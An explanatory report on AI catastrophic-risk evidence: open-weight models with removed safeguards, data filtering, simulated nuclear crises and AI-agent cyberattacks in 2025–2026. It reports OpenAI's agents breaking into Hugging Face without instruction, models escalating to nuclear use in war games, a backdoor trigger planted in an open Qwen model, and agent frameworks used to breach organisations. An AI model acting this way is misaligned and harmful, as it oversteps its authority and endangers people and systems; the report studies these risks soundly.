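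Open models with their safeguards in place were not consistently less safe than closed ones. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. But anyone who holds a model's weights can often remove its safeguards. Outsiders had already done this to two open models in the sample, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

These figures are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The requests covered 26 kinds of misuse, including keeping a group's communications secret, and the models ranged from flagships to ones small enough to run on a laptop. The graders also judged the text rather than what a person could do with it. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, many beginners failed even with AI advice. But a persistent user would probably get more out of these models than a single message does.

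CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, were narrower. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a more practical test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The model used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Rescorla worries about this delay between when a fix is made public and when users receive it.

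### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Testing a model as released doesn't show what a determined attacker could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

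The altered model almost never refused. In biology, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the company's other tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open DeepSeek model with web access. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

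The study is unusually thorough, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and the finding applies only to a 2025 model. Open models have since scored higher than o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scores 152, against 147 for o3 and 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. The index doesn't measure biology specifically and the margins of error overlap, so these scores don't prove that Kimi K2.6 is more dangerous in biology. But the reassuring result for gpt-oss can't be assumed to apply to newer models. AISI and CAISI didn't try to train the 2026 models they tested into more dangerous versions.

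### Small models on cheap hardware

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND used scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated how much computing an AI model would need to produce the material used in past cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and targeted scam emails. Ten ageing data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns he studied.

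Governments could not prevent this by limiting access to chips, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures needs more computing power than the campaigns do. But Puri simulated only the production of material, not its effect on victims, and he acknowledges that models this small may be too weak to run the campaigns successfully.

None of these campaigns would be a catastrophe, and the study matters here mainly for what it implies about access. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. If that trend continued for a while under a freeze, people could run capable models at home, and even monitoring the hosting companies would no longer be a useful way to detect misuse.

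### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. Their filter first searched every training document for terms linked to biological threats. In the two-stage version, documents with at least two such terms then went to a small classifier, which selected the ones to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version discarded everything the first stage caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

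O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the chosen topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere. Earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

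Filtering training data has a serious limit, however, because the model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. An attacker with internet access could find some of the missing material, though filtering might still stop a beginner who doesn't know what to look for.

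It is also uncertain whether the method works on large models. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on models that were tiny by 2026 standards, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found a less encouraging result in a larger model, gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in its training data, yet it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. The two findings are compatible, because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it.

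Filtering training data would probably help less against hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing software. Under a freeze, filtering could make new open models safer, but attackers could keep using the unfiltered models that developers have already released.

### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a release is how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe over some period, compared with what people could already do with the internet and existing models. OpenAI applied this idea in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests some other open model already scored about as well, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add little. Wallace and colleagues hadn't tried to make the rival models more dangerous, which if anything made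 gpt-oss look riskier by comparison.

The comparison with closed models is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. Real attackers may get much less, and they risk losing their accounts. To the extent that closed models' safeguards work, an open model of equal ability adds more risk than its scores suggest.

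Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose ten successive releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases raise the chance by one percentage point.

If AI capabilities were frozen at current levels, most of the marginal risk would come from the first open model to reach a given level. Later models at that level would add little risk unless they were cheaper or ran on smaller machines. The risk to everyone would therefore depend largely on the least cautious developer able to build such a model, and restraint by other developers would mostly delay the risk.

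### The case for releasing weights

Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the software executive Philip Rathle says Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, but that did not prevent the attack.

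Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case gives Delangue's argument only limited support, since few hospitals employ AI engineers. Defenders also have to trust the models they download. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a trigger in an open Qwen model that caused the model to reveal a project's passwords and keys.

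Open weights are also useful for safety research, and some of AISI's own work requires them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open models as public goods, partly because outsiders can inspect how their developers trained them. The company, which releases open models itself, accepts that release is irreversible and proposes to do it in stages while defences improve.

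Keeping the weights closed is also risky because it concentrates power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models make it harder for a government to control access to information. The argument is stronger under a freeze, because no rival could overtake the leaders with a better model. If a few companies and governments held the only copies of the best models, they could use them to entrench a regime. An open model of equal ability would remove that advantage, though the regime would still have more computers and control of the police.

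Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for more open models, sells the chips those models run on. Anthropic, which urges caution, sells access to closed models.

Some people would rather improve open models than restrict them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, since most of the capable open models are now Chinese. That could give hospitals and small companies more trustworthy models to run, but it would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least safe model available.

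## Simulated crises: AI in military decisions and nuclear escalation

Leaders who want to avoid a nuclear war could still start one by acting on a false warning or misreading a rival, whereas misusing a model to cause a catastrophe requires intent. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, even if humanity eventually recovered.

Armed forces could give AI three jobs. It can control a weapon, for example by steering a drone to its target after the operator loses contact. It could control a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. AI can also advise commanders by summarising intelligence, suggesting targets and comparing plans. No nuclear-armed government says it lets AI decide on a launch, but advice from AI is already common. That advice could raise the risk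 of nuclear war even if people made every decision.

### How advice could contribute to a nuclear war

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Software that assembles the evidence in two minutes instead of ten could give leaders more time to think, but it could also lead them to act sooner, especially if they expect the other side to be just as fast. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

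False warnings of nuclear attack are older than AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have caught the error without him. But he considered what an American attack would probably look like, which the computer did not, and he was willing to contradict the computer's warning.

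Better software could reduce false alarms and still make a mistaken launch more likely. The yearly chance of such a launch is roughly the number of serious false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that leaders act on a given alarm. If there is one serious false alarm every ten years and leaders would act on one in a thousand, the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI cut the alarms to one a century, but leaders came to trust the system enough to act on one in fifty, the yearly chance would double to 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the growth in trust is realistic. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

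Telling officers to distrust the computer wouldn't solve the problem, because they can then reject correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

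An AI agent could also create a crisis by hacking. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. The country under attack might have minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the intrusion or lost control of the software.

### What models do when they play the leaders

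A model could also give bad advice by recommending escalation where a person would hold back. Researchers have tested for this by having models play leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that models acting for fictional nations tended to escalate and enter arms races. The models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date.

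*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president. The teams first set rules for confronting a crowd of Chinese militia vessels, including how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams chose a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately.

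The models often made the same choices as the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The count was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. Even after a de-escalatory first move, the experts had a 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The difference between the experts and GPT-4 was well within the margin of error.

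The models' responses to instructions were stranger. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. No model's choices changed significantly when the researchers described all the simulated players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths. A commander who asked one of these models to act as a cautious adviser might have received the same recommendation as without that request.

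In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a fictional nuclear power, six times against each rival and once against itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would replace it with something more extreme.

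At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of games (20 of 21), and the level of threatening to destroy cities in 76%. The shares for each model count both sides of its game against itself:

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
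| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages represent three cases of full nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

### How much of this the rules explain

Much of the escalation probably came from the design of the game. Each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding was therefore usually a losing move. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options without their numerical values, but they could see who was gaining territory. Threats against cities also gained much less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon, which was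 another reason to use one. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the result.

Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. One told the players that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A human player who believed this might also have attacked. Nobody had people play Payne's game, so there is no way to tell how much of the escalation is specific to language models.

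The 95% figure may also overstate how often the models fired a weapon, because it includes every choice ranked at or above limited nuclear use, and two of the higher-ranked choices are only threats. The accident rate of 10% per move is also invented. At that rate, ten nuclear-level moves would produce at least one accident 65% of the time, and nobody knows how that compares with a real crisis.

But the scoring rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the same rules when a game had a deadline. It usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost every one of those it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached at least limited nuclear use every time and won 75% of them. Payne attributes the change to time pressure. The deadline games also had different scenarios, some about national survival, so the comparison doesn't isolate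 the effect of time. However, GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a deadline game about mining rights.

This inconsistency is better evidence about AI military advice than the headline rate of nuclear use. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have thought it cautious, and might then have received very different recommendations from it in a fast crisis. The twenty-one games show that this can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often.

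Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Playing a president also differs from advising a president's staff, who would weigh a model's advice against that of diplomats, generals and allies. Those people may remember earlier crises and would have to live with the result. Researchers could measure the effect of advice by giving a model to a randomly chosen half of the teams in a game like the one Lamparth and colleagues ran, and seeing whether those teams escalated more. Neither Payne nor Lamparth and colleagues ran this experiment.

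### Whether officers would follow bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to machines in a simpler military task. It measured *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot.

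In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people accepted bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI.

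This is encouraging, since the cadets had military training and some education in AI. Kahn and colleagues can't show that the training caused the difference, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to it. Also, the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they were told it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference. The advice was no more accurate when the adviser was described as well tested, so an army that exaggerated how well it had tested a system could mislead even careful officers. Paying attention to testing is sensible only if the claims about it are honest.

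An aircraft identification is much easier to check than a language model's strategic advice. In the easy rounds, the cadets could look at the wings and tail again, but a staff officer reading a fluent summary of hundreds of intelligence reports may have no time to open any of them. If standing orders require the officer to accept the system's output, the officer's own good judgment may not help. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require people to trust a system more than is warranted.

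### Models in military service

The best-documented military advisory tool of this kind is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. It helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

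Maven began as an image-recognition project, but the military has since started using language models too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the version of Maven used against Iran included Claude. Public accounts of these systems contain much more information about their speed than about how often they were wrong or how often officers rejected their suggestions.

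A dispute over the limits on such use became public in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing models were too unreliable for such weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged this in court, while OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented Claude from recommending targets to an officer who made the final decision.

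Using AI to choose conventional targets could raise nuclear risk indirectly. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a similarly fast campaign against China or Russia might destroy radars or command posts that also served the country's nuclear forces. Its leaders could then conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming. Liao says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war, so the argument is plausible but has no documented case.

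### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the launch decision, but not the warnings and recommendations that lead up to it.

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement added that AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. It compares them to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings.

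An incident channel could still help if an AI agent broke into a nuclear network and the agent's owner needed to explain quickly that this was an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of such an incident should reach both countries' leaders quickly. But the other side would have to believe the explanation, and a government preparing a real attack could offer the same one.

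In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Support for a broader rule also seems weak. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state backed a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru is not a reliable outlet, so this claim needs confirmation.

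Even a binding promise of human involvement could mean little if a government could meet it by giving an officer ten seconds to press "approve". Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the term for different levels of automation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent reviews, audit logs and tests with human operators for AI in military decisions and systems close to nuclear weapons. Such tests could include deliberate false alarms to check whether officers notice the mistake and have time to reject it.

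## Recorded cyberattacks carried out with AI agents

Hackers already use AI agents for much of their work, so researchers can judge the danger of cyberattacks from real incidents as well as tests. These attacks are deliberate, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being told to.

### What a test network leaves out

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network is a demanding test of what an agent can do alone. No 2025-level model had completed all the steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10. That improvement could be luck, because two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time in ten attempts each.

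Nobody was defending AISI's network, so the model could make clumsy moves without consequence. In a real company, such moves may lead staff to cut off its access. AISI also built the network with a route to the attack's final goal, which a well-run company's network may not have.

Mock attacks by human testers show how much the outcome can depend on the defenders. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out on infrastructure organisations at their request. At the first, the testers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. At the second, staff caught and isolated the initial intrusion. The testers then had to continue as though they had already got in, and staff still intercepted some of their activity.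 AISI's test is better evidence of an agent's chances against the first organisation than against the second.

### From espionage to automated break-ins

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used a 2025 version of Claude against about 30 technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That percentage overstates the AI's independence, because people still decided when to move from scouting to attack, which stolen credentials to use and what data to keep.

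Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), though it also worked faster than any human team could. China's embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency had confirmed it. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, treats the case as a notable advance but says the operation's impact is unknown.

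Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The attacker set the tasks and left the models to work out the intermediate steps. The Straits Times, citing the security company Check Point, reports that the breach compromised about 400 million tax, civil registry, vehicle, patient and electoral records. That is about three records for every person in Mexico.

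Incident responders were slower than AI companies to call this a new era. In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Google's threat report in September, summarised in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, still found no attackers running fully autonomous operations against real targets. It also described a hacker who planned, built and ran a campaign in under six hours with an AI coding chatbot, and stole thousands of credentials.

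On 16 November Google reported that it had now seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, with no person involved. The evidence was a tool called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The tool analyzed published security fixes and attacked websites that had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims.

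The change between the two reports is smaller than some headlines suggest, such as TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* points out that Google distinguished what it saw from an attack that is autonomous at every stage. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the hackers used the automated process to gain unauthorised access to organisations. But according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not say how many organisations, and it did not establish that the tool's own exploits led to the stolen data. The company also has a commercial interest, and its short public announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, goes straight from the threat to Google's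 own defence product.

### The autumn 2026 wave

An *agentic offensive framework* is software that directs language models through the stages of a cyberattack. Several, including ARTEX and Cairn, began as legitimate tools for testing a company's own defences. Anyone could download them for free, and criminals and state-backed groups quickly adopted them in the second half of 2026.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI agent framework, on 13 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI said attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the framework let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

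Investigators have reported these results for campaigns with AI agents in that period:

| Campaign | AI used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut print servers, August | A DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex software | 395 organisations breached in 48 countries |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese group | ARTEX | About 140 targets breached in 11 days |
| South Korean financial institutions | ARTEX | Personal data of about 67,000 people taken |
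| ConnectWise backup customers | ARTEX | Access to more than 2,250 client systems |
| One Chinese-speaking hacker, from 25 September | Cairn, with DeepSeek and Claude Code | Over 100 companies breached |

According to the security company GreyNoise, the PaperCut attacker took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to the first victim. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. The campaign started four days after the flaws became public, so organisations that took a week to install the fix were still vulnerable when it began.

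The last case in the table gives the best idea of what such an attack costs. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes how the researcher Snorre Fagerland watched the hacker's agents through an installation of Cairn left open to the internet. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. They tried more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in. Deere, the farm equipment maker, had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and the home appliance company SharkNinja said the hack affected only a site with product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

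About 8% of these attempts succeeded, which is enough for a hacker who doesn't care which companies he breaches but a poor rate for one who has to get into a particular power company. Some attackers don't pay for the models they use. Amazon found a campaign that stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for its search for more keys. Victims of this kind of theft have faced fraudulent bills above $100,000 a day, according to TechRadar's account of Google's report.

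Official agencies agree that the attackers' methods are mostly old. In guidance published on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the frameworks mainly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. On 30 November, CISA said that the frameworks don't change attackers' methods or the flaws they target but let them work "at a greater speed and scale". CISA had dealt with numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations, though MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that the agency gave no count.

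Anthropic's September 2026 report described a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about 50 organisations, including some operators of critical infrastructure. In one month, the group's AI agents found more than a dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities in network equipment. Attacks using such vulnerabilities, called *zero days*, have also increased. Google's figures show an average of eight a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI, and the August count could be a fluke.

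The size of the wave of attacks is uncertain. The company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, and Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running frameworks of this kind. Security testers also use these tools legitimately, so neither figure is a count of attackers. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of all kinds in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just as the wave began, so its figures are a baseline for next year's.

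Freezing AI capabilities would do little to stop these attacks. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, partly because the models raised no observable objection when the user described the work as security testing. Attackers evidently don't need the best model of 2026 to break into poorly defended websites. ARTEX's developer made the code unavailable on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version continue to spread.

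### What AI did in the Binance theft

The largest loss of the period came on 29 October, when thieves stole about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's report, AI played a much smaller part in the theft than the amount might suggest.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes an attack that began in June, when a Binance engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the thieves had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September they put another employee through a fake job interview and infected his computer with a coding assignment. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines, which gave them a route to the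 systems that authorise transactions.

The thieves used AI as bait at one point and as a way through the company's network at another. The published account includes no claim that an AI agent planned or ran the theft, and people spent months deceiving employees. The case illustrates that a company's own AI tools can give an intruder access he would otherwise have to get another way, though nobody has shown whether the thieves could have succeeded without the tool.

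The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation. By early November, Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion missing. It promised to bear the cost itself. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* says the findings are preliminary.

### How far this is from catastrophe

The worst cyberattacks on record happened before language models were useful to hackers. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and did damage commonly estimated at $4 billion. The Russian military released NotPetya the following month, and the White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion, which is only about 0.01% of the world's yearly output. Both programs spread automatically from one computer to another. The Binance theft was of similar size in dollars, but it mostly moved money to the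 thieves, whereas NotPetya wiped computers that companies needed to ship goods and make medicines.

No public account of the AI-assisted attacks described here mentions a death or destroyed equipment. The NCSC said, in a statement quoted by the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal, that some organisations lost services as well as being breached. Deaths from such disruption are hard to detect. WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and a later study found no rise in mortality. After a ransomware attack on a London laboratory company in 2024, a hospital concluded that a delayed blood test had contributed to one patient's death.

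CISA confirmed in its alert that attackers with AI agents have already got into organisations that run infrastructure. Turning off the power or poisoning the water is much harder, because the attacker has to get from the office network to the machines that control the equipment and understand that particular plant. Safety devices and staff who can work the controls by hand also have to fail. The hackers who cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent months preparing, and engineers restored the supply within hours by going to the substations. A hospital can divert ambulances and go back to paper records, with some harm to patients, if the disruption is short and neighbouring hospitals are still working.

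To kill very many people, an attacker would probably have to disable many sites at once and keep them down for weeks. Suppose that a lasting national blackout required at least ten of twenty grid operators to fail together, and that each attack succeeded independently 8% of the time, as in the Reuters case. The chance of a blackout would then be about one in a million. This figure is only an illustration, since most grid operators are better defended than an online shop. But if the operators all depended on the same vulnerable software, one flaw could expose them all, and the chance could be far higher.

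The states most able to mount such an attack work differently from the autumn's hackers. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, says groups linked to Beijing are embedding themselves in American infrastructure so that they can disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing" (Executive Gov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*). To do that, they must stay hidden for a long time. Current agent frameworks are easy to detect. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", but expects them to become stealthier. Better software around the models might be enough to make them so, which means it could happen even under a freeze on model capabilities. The NCSC thinks hostile states will probably carry out repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, though these could range from a brief disruption to something much worse.

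### What defenders have achieved

Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers exploit them. Bell's *Google's AI agent 'Big Sleep' just stopped a cyberattack before it started* reports that in 2025 Google's agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were about to exploit. Google says its discovery of another flaw "may have prevented" a planned mass attack. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security specialists and said the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the engine that powers Chrome, which Google then fixed.

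Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, is a larger attempt to do this. It gives selected technology companies and maintainers of open-source software access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic said at the outset that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, most of them still unrepaired. The flaws Mythos found in Firefox are still the most concrete result. These counts show that the model is useful to defenders, but they don't measure how many attacks defenders have prevented.

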